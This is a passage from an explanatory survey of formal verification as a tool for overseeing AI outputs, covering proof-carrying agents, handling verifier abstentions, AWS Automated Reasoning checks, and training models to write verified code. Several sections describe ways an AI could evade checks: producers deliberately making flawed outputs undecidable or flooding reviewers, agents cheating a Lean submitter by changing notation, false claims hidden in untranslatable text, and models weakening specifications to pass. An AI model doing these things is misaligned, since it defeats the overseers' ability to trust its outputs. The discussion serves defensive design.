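The agent plans to book the room and then order lunch. A validator starts with nothing booked and nothing spent, and applies the actions in order. It checks each action's preconditions before applying it and the spending limit afterward. Spending rises to $300 and then $450, and the plan ends with both a room and lunch, so the validator accepts it. If the agent orders lunch first, the validator refutes the plan at that step because there is no room yet. The plan needs no separate certificate because the validator can check it by applying its actions.

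Now suppose the caterer gives a price only on request. The validator has to use the interval [0, ∞) for the price, so spending after lunch lies in [300, ∞). Some of those values are within the limit and others are not, and the validator abstains. The agent can fix this with a guard:

```
book the room
ask the caterer for a price p
if p <= 200: order lunch from the caterer at price p
else: order sandwiches elsewhere for 120
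```

Spending is at most $500 if the agent uses the caterer and $420 if it buys sandwiches. Both branches end with a room and lunch, so the validator accepts the plan. If the agent stopped when the caterer was too expensive, the plan would stay within the limit, but the validator could not show that it always provided lunch. The result also depends on the caterer charging the price it quoted.

Certifying that no plan exists is harder, because the certificate has to rule out every series of actions. An invariant can sometimes do this. Suppose the cheapest lunch costs $250. The invariant is that, at every point, the agent has spent at least $300 if the room is booked, plus at least $250 if lunch is ordered. This is true at the start and every action keeps it true, so any plan that provides both must cost at least $550. The checker tests each kind of action once, without listing the plans.

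Many problems have no invariant this simple, and the certificate may have to describe a huge set of reachable states. Fifty yes-or-no facts allow 2^50 possible states, which is more than a thousand trillion. Even a plan can be too long to be a practical certificate. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 64 discs takes a few lines to describe, but its shortest solution has 2^64 − 1 moves.

### Agents that prove each action

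An agent often can't write its whole plan in advance, because what it should do next depends on what it finds out. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) therefore require a proof for each action. The people involved agree on a formal contract with clauses that must hold at all times, such as a total budget. The agent can act only through a program called the Airlock, which carries out an action only if the agent supplies a valid proof that the action respects the clauses.

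To make this precise, the contract includes a model of each tool that lists the states the system could pass through while the tool runs. The agent may see only part of the current state. For every state *s* that fits what it sees and satisfies the clauses, it has to prove that:

- the model allows at least one state *s*′ when the action starts from *s*; and
- every *s*′ that the model allows satisfies the clauses.

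Without the first condition, an agent could take an action that the model does not cover, because there would be no *s*′ to violate the clauses. The full definition also allows for changes that happen while the agent writes its proof and the Airlock checks it.

Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of an agent booking a three-night trip for at most €2,000. A limit of €600 a night would protect the budget, but it would also forbid spending €900 on the first night and €500 on each of the other two, a total of €1,900. Their agent may book those nights if it proves before each booking that the total stays within €2,000. It cannot book a hotel that pays it a commission but lacks the rating the contract requires, because it would have to prove a false statement.

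The Airlock derives this statement itself, as the receiver does in proof-carrying code. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that agents have already cheated a Lean proof-submission system by changing the notation, so that a valid proof no longer established the intended statement.

They prove that the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. This assumes that the proof checker is sound, the Airlock works as specified, the models cover everything that can happen, and the agent has no other way to act. For the proof to protect real money, the system's records must also match the world, and the clauses must express what the parties want.

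Ciliberto and colleagues formalised the framework and its proofs in Lean but left practical evaluation to later work, so it is not yet known whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough and without using too many resources. The researchers say this evaluation should count completed tasks as well as violations, because a system that rejected every action would otherwise look perfectly safe.

### Programs that declare their permissions

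*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler certificate for programs that agents write for themselves. L3M is a runtime, the software that connects a language model to files, networks and other tools. An agent can extend it with small Lean programs, and each program's type lists the kinds of access it needs. For example, a program that counts unfinished tasks in a folder declares that it reads files. If it also tried to fetch a web page without declaring network access, it would fail the type check.

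L3M admits a program only if it passes these checks, and offers it as a tool only if the agent already has the permissions the program declares. Reading the declaration is enough to learn what the program can access. Eisenach and colleagues also prove that an agent cannot give a new agent it creates more permissions than it has itself. If a malicious web page takes control of the model, the page can change what the agent tries to do but not its permissions. The agent can still cause harm within those permissions, and L3M does not prove that the agent's work is correct.

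The theorems cover individual checks, and Eisenach and colleagues argue informally that the checks work together. They have not proved that a malicious Lean program is harmless while L3M loads it. Users also have to trust the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel and several other programs.

L3M was tested on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent works on a computer, with three attempts at each task. Every setup used Claude Opus 5. The success rate was 41.7 percent when L3M gave the agent a shell, which can run arbitrary commands, without any review. It fell to 27.0 percent when the agent had only tools whose effects L3M could undo or whose reach a person had limited in advance. When the agent also could not write its own programs, the rate was 24.3 percent, a difference of one task.

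Claude Code, another agent system, scored 59.5 percent with all its permission checks turned off. L3M with a shell scored well below that even though its agent used the same model, but Eisenach and colleagues say that they had not yet tuned their system. The two L3M figures therefore show more clearly than the comparison with Claude Code how much restricting the tools lowers the score.

### Filling in a proof sketch

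A full formal proof contains many details that a language model can easily get wrong. In *ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026), the model instead writes an outline in a small formal language. Each step names a method, such as induction or splitting into cases, and may leave gaps. A trusted program called the kernel turns each step into proof obligations. For example, if a step splits on whether a condition *c* is true, the kernel has to prove the goal once assuming *c* and once assuming *c* is false.

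The kernel proves the simpler obligations itself and sends others to outside solvers, which must return certificates for a separate checker. If an obligation fails, the model receives the failed step and the reason it failed, and rewrites only that part. The kernel keeps the proofs of unchanged steps.

An accepted theorem comes with a complete proof that the kernel can replay, so users do not have to trust the language model or the solvers, but they still have to trust the code that translates obligations into the solvers' language. If that code changes the meaning of an obligation, a valid certificate may prove the wrong statement.

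Kommuru and colleagues report that ProofSketcher proved 92.2 percent of the problems in miniF2F, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, compared with 88.9 percent for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs. On ProofNet, which pairs informal mathematics with formal statements, ProofSketcher proved 44.6 percent and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 37.1 percent. These comparisons are of whole systems, so they do not show how much the outlines contributed.

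ProofSketcher allows a limited number of repairs and then rejects the theorem, which amounts to an abstention.

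## What should an overseer do when the verifier abstains?

When the verifier abstains, the overseer must choose between releasing the output, which may let an error through, and withholding it, which may waste good work. Statisticians have studied a similar choice, called selective prediction, since the 1950s. In selective prediction, a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) may decline to answer when it is unsure.

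### Chow's rule

Chow described the best rule for abstaining in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Let ε be the loss from abstaining and *r*(*x*) the expected loss from the classifier's best answer to an input *x*. The classifier should answer if *r*(*x*) < ε, abstain if *r*(*x*) > ε, and do either if they are equal. Each decision affects only one input, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss each time minimizes the total expected loss.

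If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, *r*(*x*) is the probability that the answer is wrong. With ε = 0.1, the classifier should answer only when the probability that its answer is right is above 90 percent. The rule depends on accurate probabilities, so an overconfident classifier will answer too often.

People often find it hard to assign a loss to an abstention. They can instead set a maximum error rate and answer as many inputs as possible, or fix the share of inputs to answer and make as few errors as possible. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule. The classifier answers when the expected loss *r*(*x*) of its answer is below some threshold and abstains when it is above. Exactly at the threshold, it sometimes has to choose at random. A team that can review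 180 of every 1,000 inputs, for example, could set the threshold so that the classifier abstains on 18 percent of them.

### Coverage and selective risk

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, measure such a classifier in two ways. Let *f*(*X*) be its answer to an input *X*, and *Y* the right answer. Let *g*(*X*) be 1 if it answers and 0 if it abstains, and let the loss ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With E standing for the average over all inputs:

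- coverage = E[*g*(*X*)], the share of inputs it answers
- selective risk = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*) · *g*(*X*)] / E[*g*(*X*)], the share of its answers that are wrong

A classifier that answers 80 of 100 inputs and gets 4 of them wrong has a coverage of 80 percent and a selective risk of 5 percent. Changing the threshold changes both numbers, and plotting one against the other gives a risk-coverage curve. The curve runs from answering every input to answering only when the classifier cannot be wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener call the latter perfect learning.

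They show how to do this when the correct rule is known to be in some set of candidates. The classifier keeps every candidate that fits its training examples, and answers only if all of them agree. Suppose a factory rejects bolts longer than some unknown limit, and the examples show that a 3 cm bolt passes and a 7 cm bolt fails. The limit must be somewhere between those lengths, so the classifier can safely pass anything up to 3 cm and fail anything from 7 cm, but it has to abstain on a 5 cm bolt.

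An abstract interpreter works similarly. It accepts an operation only if every value that fits its description is safe. Neither method makes errors if its assumptions hold, but both have lower coverage as a result. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with a finite set of candidate rules, coverage approaches 100 percent as training examples accumulate. There may be no guarantee if the set is infinite. For classifiers that separate inputs with a straight line or plane, they describe a distribution of inputs on which any error-free method must abstain on every input.

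Designers of learned classifiers therefore usually accept a small risk of error. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) starts from a trained network and a target risk, and uses labelled examples to choose when the network should abstain. The resulting guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the examples. A sound verifier needs no such assumption, so its acceptances remain reliable even after training changes the producer.

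### A thousand outputs

If a verifier is sound, its accepted outputs have zero selective risk with respect to the specification, so every bad output is either refuted or undecided. If the verifier accepts a share *c* of all outputs and refutes none, and a share *b* of all outputs are bad, then bad outputs make up *b*/(1 − *c*) of the undecided ones.

In a made-up example, a producer writes 1,000 outputs, 900 of them correct. The verifier accepts 600 correct ones and abstains on the other 400, which include all 100 bad ones. Bad outputs make up 10 percent of the total but 25 percent of the abstentions. Reviewers have time to read 180 outputs, which they choose at random. They catch 80 percent of the bad ones they read and never reject a correct one.

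Now suppose the overseer trains the producer to write outputs that are easier to check. The producer becomes slightly less accurate, with 870 correct outputs, but the verifier accepts 820 of them. Only 180 outputs are undecided, so the reviewers can read them all.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 900 | 870 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 600 | 820 |
| Undecided | 400 | 180 |
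| Bad outputs among the undecided | 100 (25%) | 130 (72%) |
| Bad outputs that slip through if unreviewed ones are released | 64 | 26 |
| Bad outputs that slip through if unreviewed ones are withheld | 9 | 26 |
| Good outputs delivered if unreviewed ones are withheld | 735 | 870 |

Before training, the 180 reviewed outputs include 45 bad ones, and the reviewers miss 9 of them. The 220 unreviewed outputs include another 55 bad ones, so a total of 64 bad outputs get through if the overseer releases the unreviewed outputs. After training, the reviewers read all 130 bad outputs and miss 26.

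If the overseer withholds whatever nobody has reviewed, training delivers 135 more good outputs but also 17 more bad ones. The overseer can avoid this trade-off by withholding every undecided output after training. That would deliver 820 good outputs and no bad ones, compared with 735 and 9 before training, and would need no reviewers.

After training, a reviewer's approval is also weaker evidence that an undecided output is good. Reviewers approve 144 undecided outputs before training, of which 9 (6 percent) are bad, and 76 afterwards, of which 26 (34 percent) are bad. By Chow's rule, if releasing a bad output does more than about three times as much harm as withholding an output, the overseer should now withhold even the undecided outputs that reviewers approve. An overseer who kept releasing them would lose much of the benefit of the training.

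Without reviewers, whether training helps depends on how much the overseer releases. Training raises the share of outputs that can be released at no risk from 60 to 82 percent. But an overseer who releases everything lets through 130 bad outputs after training, compared with 100 before. If the overseer releases accepted outputs first and then undecided ones at random, training reduces the number of bad outputs released as long as the overseer releases less than about 94 percent of all outputs.

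The example assumes that reviewers catch 80 percent of bad outputs whether those make up a quarter or three-quarters of what they read. It also assumes that the outputs the verifier can't decide are no harder for people to judge after training. If training removes the easy cases and leaves only hard ones, reviewers may catch a smaller share.

### Policies for undecided outputs

The simplest policy is to reject everything the verifier can't decide, as the Linux kernel does with eBPF programs. In the example, this rejects 300 good outputs before training but only 50 afterwards, so the policy becomes more practical as coverage rises.

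An overseer can also return the output to the producer with the verifier's feedback and ask for a revision. *VeriCoT* describes a system that checks whether the steps in a language model's written reasoning follow logically. When the model used the feedback to correct itself, the share of its reasoning that passed rose by an average of 46 percent in relative terms. The share of tasks whose answer was both verified and correct rose by 41 percent, so the model was mostly doing more than rewording wrong answers until they passed.

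Repeated attempts are safe only if the verifier is sound. If a verifier wrongly accepts 1 percent of bad outputs, and its mistakes are independent, a producer that submits 50 bad versions has about a 39 percent chance of having at least one accepted. A sound verifier would accept none of them. But if the specification has gaps, retries can still produce a version that meets it without meeting the original request, so the overseer should compare the final version with that request.

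Revisions also take computing time, and at some point it is better to give up. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, study a similar decision for a language model partway through a solution. In their version of Chow's rule, the model stops when its estimated chance of reaching a correct answer falls below the value of the fallback, such as handing the problem to a person. Each time the model writes a token, a short piece of text, a small network estimates this chance from the model's internal activity.

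They tested the rule on OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, with two fairly small models. Phi-3 solved 16 percent of the problems when it had to answer them all. When it could abandon 90 percent of its attempts, 64 percent of its remaining answers were right, compared with 34 percent under older methods. Qwen2.5 went from 43 percent to 91 percent with the rule and 75 percent with the older methods. An overseer could apply the same rule to revisions and stop when the chance of acceptance no longer justifies another attempt.

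A third policy is to send the output to a person. Reviewers do more good if they start with the outputs that are most likely to be bad or would do the most damage, rather than choosing at random. The verifier can also report which proof obligation it could not settle. In the example, the reviewers look through whole outputs, but they would have much less to read if they knew that the only open question was whether *d* stays between 0 and 9.

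Finally, the overseer can run an undecided program in a restricted setting, for instance without network access, with guards on risky operations, or on a copy of the data. This reduces the harm a bad program does if it gets past review. The restrictions must themselves be trustworthy, though, and some good programs can't do their job under them. Restriction also doesn't suit outputs that do harm when someone believes them, such as a false theorem or a wrong dose.

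These policies work well in sequence. A producer might get three attempts to revise, after which a reviewer looks at the important cases and the overseer rejects the rest.

### Producers that aim for an abstention

The undecided outputs so far have been accidents, but a producer with bad aims might create them on purpose. Suppose it wants a program to contain a flaw that the specification forbids. A sound verifier will never accept the program, but the producer can use a procedure like Bruni and colleagues' to keep the verifier from rejecting it. The flawed program is then one of many undecided programs, most of them harmless and undecided for ordinary reasons.

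A flawed program's chance of getting through depends on what the overseer does with unreviewed outputs. Before training, the chance is 64 percent if the overseer releases them and 9 percent if the overseer withholds them. After training, it is 20 percent either way, because a reviewer reads every output on which the verifier abstains and misses one in five of the flawed ones.

The producer can also flood the reviewers with undecided outputs. If it submits 1,000 and they can still read only 180, a flawed output gets through 86 percent of the time if the overseer releases unread outputs by default, but less than 4 percent of the time if the overseer withholds them. Flooding therefore helps the producer only if the overseer releases unread work. If the overseer withholds it, flooding still keeps reviewers from approving other people's good outputs.

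Rejecting every undecided output removes the producer's incentive to hide flaws by making outputs undecidable, because nothing is released without the verifier's acceptance. Asking for revisions also removes it, if the overseer rejects whatever is still undecided at the end. Human review only reduces the incentive. Running the program in a restricted setting removes it if the flaw can do no harm there, but not if someone later moves the program out because it seemed to behave well. Even under strict rejection, the producer can still look for flaws that the specification does not mention, and can sabotage useful work by making it undecidable. Producers without bad aims can also drift towards undecided outputs if training rewards such outputs.

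### Releasing outputs within an error budget

Some organisations will find it impractical to withhold everything unverified, and may prefer to limit the error rate of what they release. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) proposes a way to do this while the model keeps changing. Its example is a hospital that runs its own medical question-answering model and updates it every week. The hospital's contract requires that no more than 5 percent of the answers it releases fail an automatic check, such as one for wrong doses.

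The model gives each answer an uncertainty score, based on how often five attempts at the same question agree. The hospital releases the answer if the score is below a threshold. The check's verdict doesn't affect that decision, but it helps set the threshold for later answers. The method is useful when verdicts arrive late, since a hospital that had the verdict in time could withhold every flagged answer.

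For each of 15 possible thresholds, the method keeps a running total that behaves like a gambler's winnings. The total starts at 1. Let α be the error budget and λ the size of the bet. Whenever an answer falls within the threshold, the method multiplies the total by

- 1 + λα if the answer passes the check
- 1 − λ(1 − α) if the check flags it

If the true failure rate at that threshold is α or more, these bets are fair or losing ones, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the total ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. When the total does reach 1/δ, the method treats the threshold as safe. It uses the most permissive safe threshold and releases nothing if there is none.

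With a 5 percent budget and a fixed bet of 0.5, each pass multiplies the total by 1.025 and each failure multiplies it by 0.525. Reaching 20, which corresponds to δ = 0.05, takes 122 passes in a row, and each failure undoes about 26 passes. The real method adjusts its bets as it goes and requires a higher total because it tests all the thresholds at once. Since the method starts by releasing nothing, the check must also be run on answers that the hospital withholds.

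Khosravi and Huo prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the failure rate among released answers stays below α plus a margin at every moment, not just on average in the long run. The margin shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers released. The proof assumes that higher scores go with more failures, that the model changes only between rounds, and that its failure rate doesn't drift too far while a threshold is in use. Any drift widens the margin.

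They first replayed recorded answers from eight benchmarks in medicine, law, finance and other fields as 480 streams, and the method never exceeded its budget. In the main comparison it released between 29 and 72 percent of the answers, depending on the benchmark. In five live tests, with models that were still being trained, it stayed within budget in all 100 runs and released at least half of the answers. The runs reshuffled the same 10,300 rounds, so they are not 100 independent deployments. The budgets were also loose, ranging from 15 to 40 percent in the live tests, compared with the hospital's 5 percent.

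Khosravi and Huo then tested 16 setups, each with 10 streams of answers in deliberately difficult orders. The method again stayed within budget every time, but in 9 setups it did so by releasing nothing. So an overseer may get safety but no useful output when there is a sudden change.

This kind of guarantee suits ordinary errors better than deliberate ones. A 5 percent error budget allows 500 failures in 10,000 answers, and a producer with bad aims could use those failures for the most harmful answers. The guarantee is also hard to apply to outputs that a formal verifier has left undecided, because the method learns from verdicts. The overseer would need another check that eventually determines whether those outputs were good, and Khosravi and Huo leave fallible checks to later work.

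### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a verifier that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy, such as its rules on parental leave. The verifier can abstain in several ways. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) announced its general release in August.

Language models first translate the policy into logical rules, which experts at the company can correct. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises, such as how long an employee has worked there, and claims, such as that the employee qualifies for leave. If the translations agree, a logic solver checks whether the rules and premises imply each claim.

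Suppose a policy gives parental leave to employees who have worked for at least a year and submitted a form, and to nobody else. The examples below adapt those in AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, and the last column summarises the advice in AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises imply the claim | "You have two years' service and sent the form, so you qualify" | Show the answer |
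| Invalid | They imply that the claim is false | "You have three months' service, so you qualify" | Rewrite it, and block it if that fails |
| Satisfiable | They imply neither | "You have two years' service, so you qualify" | Add the missing condition or ask the user |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules, or the rules contradict each other | A question about someone who works negative hours | Ask the user, then check the policy |
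| Translation ambiguous | The translations disagree | "They qualify", without saying who | Ask the user what they meant |
| Too complex | The text exceeds the processing limits | An answer with hundreds of linked claims | Split it up, or say that it could not be verified |
| No translations | The text does not match anything in the policy | A question about the weather | Show it unchecked, or use another filter |

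Only the first two verdicts settle whether the claim is right. The other five are abstentions, but each calls for a different response, and reporting them all as "unknown" would hide which one is needed. For a satisfiable claim, the solver also gives one case in which the claim is true and one in which it is false.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives an example where those cases matter. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot says that this is not enough. With the normal senior discount, the visit costs $35.75. But the park also sells credits at a reduced rate, and using $15 of them brings the total down to $35.34, even though it lowers the discount. The solver found both cases and returned "satisfiable", whereas two language models that judged the answer themselves called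 it valid.

AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct answers. The closest figure in An and colleagues' results is 99.4 percent for what they call soundness. This isn't soundness in the usual sense, since it allows some wrong acceptances. It is also a share of all decisions, so a checker that accepted nothing would score 100 percent. Selective risk gives a less flattering picture. These are the results on a benchmark of 1,131 valid answers and 558 others, apart from a few that caused errors:

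| Checker | Answers accepted | Wrongly accepted | Selective risk | Share of valid answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, all three translations agree | 179 | 10 | 5.6% | 14.9% |
| Amazon's checks, two of three agree | 205 | 14 | 6.8% | 16.9% |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 344 | 27 | 7.8% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 671 | 49 | 7.3% | 55.0% |

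The first three rows form a risk-coverage curve: requiring stricter agreement between translations leads to fewer acceptances and a smaller share of errors among them. But when a language model from 2025 simply judged the answers itself, it accepted almost four times as many as the strictest version of the checks, and its selective risk was only 1.7 percentage points higher. The checks do have the advantage of showing which rules support a verdict, so a person can audit it.

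The errors are more likely to come from the translation than from the solver. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains that the solver's step is mathematically sound but the translation can be wrong. A "valid" verdict also covers only what the models could translate. In AWS's example, a student claims the right to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the verdict may be "valid".

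The company that uses the checks has to choose its own policy for abstentions, because the checks only return verdicts and never block an answer. AWS suggests letting the chatbot rewrite a failed answer two to five times, then showing either a default message or the best version with a warning. Showing the best version gives users more answers, but it also lets through answers the checks couldn't decide.

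AWS tells companies to treat untranslated text as a warning sign, yet its sample code for combining verdicts ranks "no translations" as less serious than "valid". An answer with one valid claim and one untranslated claim therefore counts as valid overall, so a producer with bad aims could put a false statement in the part that the checks can't translate. A company can also skip the checks by accident. If a developer forgets to mark the text that needs checking, some requests go through with no error message, and the only sign is a zero in one field of the response.

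## Can AI models learn to write code that a verifier accepts?

Having fewer undecided outputs helps an overseer, however it handles them. For programs, reducing their number depends largely on whether the AI model that writes the code can also write the proof annotations. The best models can now do this for most benchmark tasks, if they have a precise specification and can revise their work using the verifier's error messages. Smaller models do much worse, but researchers have had some success in training them.

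### What the model has to write

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, illustrate the task with a program that searches an array *a* for a number *x*. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with its own verifier. In simplified notation, it is:

```
Find(a, x) returns i
  ensures 0 <= i <= length(a)
  ensures if i < length(a) then a[i] = x
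  ensures a[k] != x for every k from 0 to i - 1

  i = 0
  while i < length(a):
    invariant 0 <= i <= length(a)
    invariant a[k] != x for every k from 0 to i - 1
    if a[i] = x: return i
    i = i + 1
  return i
```

The three "ensures" lines are the specification. They require the program to return the first position of *x*, or the length of the array if *x* is not there. The two "invariant" lines are proof annotations, and the rest is the implementation.

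If the program finds *x* at position *i*, the second invariant guarantees that *x* did not appear earlier. If the loop reaches the end of the array, the same invariant guarantees that *x* is not in the array. As with the earlier list program, Dafny's proof fails without the invariants.

Ma and colleagues turn programs like this into two kinds of task. In annotation repair, the model gets the specification and a correct implementation, and writes the annotations. In code generation, it gets only the specification and writes everything else.

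Verus, like Dafny, breaks a program into proof obligations and passes them to an automatic solver, so the model only has to help where the solver can't complete a proof. The solver may run out of time even on a correct program with good annotations. In Lean, the model usually writes the function first and then a separate proof that it meets the specification. Lean mostly checks the steps it is given, so when a correct program stays undecided, it is usually because the model couldn't find a proof.

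### How often models succeed

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues provide a baseline from September 2025 in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*. They tested nine models on "vericoding", which means writing verified code from a formal specification. The benchmark has thousands of tasks, most of which need less than 100 lines of code. Models usually had five attempts at each task and received the verifier's error messages after each failure.

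| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

People usually quote the figures in the last column, but no single model achieved them. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus is harder than Dafny partly because the model must handle the limits of machine arithmetic, such as overflow. They think the models did badly in Lean because their training had covered mathematical proofs more than proofs about code. In a small sample of successes they inspected by hand, about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were poor translations from another language, so some successes were easier than they should have been.

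Models have since improved considerably. On DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs with their annotations removed, the best result was 68 percent in June 2024 and 89 percent when Bursuc and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an agent system that used Gemini 3.1 Pro to verify 725 of the programs, or 92.7 percent. The programs were already correct, so these figures measure how much a model can raise a verifier's coverage by adding annotations alone.

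In Lean, results depend heavily on whether the model can revise its proofs. *Eureka* (2026) collects results on Verina, the benchmark on which Amrollahi and colleagues' pipeline proved about 20 percent of the functions that passed their tests. General-purpose models proved between 10.6 and 19.6 percent of Verina, even with 128 attempts at each task. Four agent systems that used Lean's feedback to revise their work each proved at least 84.7 percent, and one, Aleph Prover, proved all of it. The systems used different models and computing budgets, so feedback may not account for the whole difference.

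Changing the verifier can also help. When VeriContest, a set of 1,007 competitive-programming problems in Rust, came out in 2026, the best model wrote an accepted Verus proof on its first attempt for only 13.95 percent of them, even though it had the correct code. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the programs and specifications into Lean and had agents prove them there. Every current frontier model they tried proved nearly all of a sample of ten theorems, and more reasoning effort mostly just increased the cost. An overseer who uses this method also has to trust the translation. Serbanuta and colleagues checked it by running the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and all the outputs matched the originals'.

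### Proving a whole library

Benchmark tasks are short, so results on them are weak evidence of how well models can handle large bodies of verified software. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) tests a system called Aria on a much harder target, Iris, which is a library for proving that programs work correctly when several threads share memory. Iris is written for Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and proving one of its lemmas can take an expert days.

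Kan and colleagues deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris and kept the statements. Aria gave each lemma to Claude Opus 4.7, which had no internet access and could choose its own approach. If Coq rejected a proof, the model received the failed step and what was left to prove, and could try again up to 30 times.

Aria proved every lemma. It proved 79 percent of them on the first attempt, and the hardest took 28 retries. The run used about 380 hours of model time, or a little over five minutes per lemma. Aria also proved 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries and all 318 lemmas in a library about regular languages, of which an earlier system had proved about one in eight.

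Iris is public, so Claude may have seen the original proofs in training. Kan and colleagues report that, apart from trivial one-line proofs, Aria's proofs differ from the published ones. They also gave Aria 72 lemmas from an unfinished version of Iris in Lean, for which no Lean proofs existed, and it proved them all. But the corresponding Coq lemmas already had proofs, so the ideas were not entirely new.

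Aria also benefited from people having already divided the theory into lemmas. The Lean version splits its material into smaller steps, with 72 lemmas compared with 49 in the Coq version. Aria proved 90 percent of the Lean lemmas on the first attempt and 76 percent of the Coq lemmas. Kan and colleagues did not test whether a model could design such a library itself.

### Training on accepted programs

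Aria used an existing model without further training. Wilf and colleagues instead trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, to write verified Rust. They used self-play, in which AI models generate their own practice problems. The method has two roles, a solver that writes programs and a proposer that writes specifications, and it repeats these steps:

1. The solver makes ten attempts at each specification in a pool, and Verus checks them.
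2. The researchers retrain the solver on the accepted programs, using at most one for each specification.
3. The proposer sees 12 specifications, labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to how often the solver succeeded. It then writes new ones at a requested level of difficulty.
4. Verus removes malformed specifications, and the rest join the pool.

The solver never trains on human-written solutions. It also doesn't train on rejected programs, because some of them may be correct.

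The researchers started the pool with 274 specifications translated from Dafny, and then tested the solver on Verus versions of two standard sets of programming problems, MBPP and HumanEval. They compared it with AlphaVerus, which prompts a model with examples but does no training, and with a solver trained only on the original specifications. These are the success rates for a single attempt:

| Method | MBPP | HumanEval |
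|---|---|---|
| AlphaVerus | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Training without new specifications | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Self-play | 25.3% | 16.2% |

The largest gain came when the pool started with the MBPP specifications, which brought self-play to 36.8 percent on MBPP, 9.6 times the score from training without new specifications.

Filtering out the programs that Verus rejected was essential. When the researchers trained the solver on all its programs instead, its success rate on MBPP fell from 25.3 to 11.3 percent, about what it achieved without any new specifications. Proposing the specifications gradually also helped. On the Dafny-derived problems, the solver's success rate was 21.0 percent when 1,000 new specifications were proposed all at once and 42.3 percent when they were spread over five rounds.

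But with this method, the model learns nothing from a specification if all ten attempts fail, even if one of them needed only one more invariant for the proof to succeed.

### Giving credit for partial proofs

Ma and colleagues address this by rewarding a model for each proof obligation it meets. They sort the obligations into five categories:

- postconditions, which must hold when the program finishes
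- preconditions, which must hold when one part of the program calls another
- safety, such as staying within the bounds of an array
- loop invariants
- termination, meaning that the program eventually stops

For each category *c*, let *N*<sub>*c*</sub> be the number of obligations in the task, *e*<sub>*c*</sub> the number of failures the verifier reports, and *w*<sub>*c*</sub> a weight. The obligation ratio is

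Ω = Σ *w*<sub>*c*</sub>*r*<sub>*c*</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>*c*</sub>, where *r*<sub>*c*</sub> = max(0, *N*<sub>*c*</sub> − *e*<sub>*c*</sub>) / *N*<sub>*c*</sub>

Both sums cover only the categories the task uses. In code generation, postconditions have weight 1, preconditions and safety 0.5, and the other two 0.25. Suppose a task has four postconditions and two safety obligations, and a program fails one of each. Then Ω is (1 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 1.5, or about 0.67.

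The researchers count the obligations before the model starts so that it can't raise its score by adding easy ones, such as the invariant "true". A program that doesn't compile gets a ratio of 0, since the verifier would report no failed obligations for it.

In one of their examples, the model had to annotate a program that checks whether a value appears exactly once in an array. It first claimed that the program's counter never exceeds 1, which is false if the value appears twice, and Ω was 0.33. It then replaced this with an invariant linking the counter to the program's answer, which raised Ω to 0.67. On the third attempt Ω reached 1, but Dafny could not prove an assertion the model had added. The model fixed this by stating that the part of the array the program had searched was now the whole array, and Dafny accepted the program. A pass-or-fail reward would have given the first three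 attempts the same score.

A specification doesn't list the intermediate facts that a proof needs. For annotation repair, Ma and colleagues therefore take probes from the annotations in an existing proof and hide them from the model. After the model submits its own annotations, the environment inserts each probe at its original place in the program, and the verifier tries to prove it. If the verifier succeeds, the model's annotations are strong enough to establish the same fact.

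The probes have to be separate assertions. If they were loop invariants, the verifier could assume them while proving that the loop preserves them, so they would help prove themselves. The researchers also drop any probe that the verifier can prove without annotations, which removes about two-thirds of those in DafnyBench. Most DafnyBench tasks have no probes left, so the probes mainly help with the harder tasks. Code generation doesn't use the probes.

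### Stopping the model from cheating

A model can get a program accepted without solving the task, for example by changing the specification. In the array-search example, it could delete the third "ensures" line and always return the length of the array, which satisfies the other two. It could also add a precondition that the array is empty and return 0.

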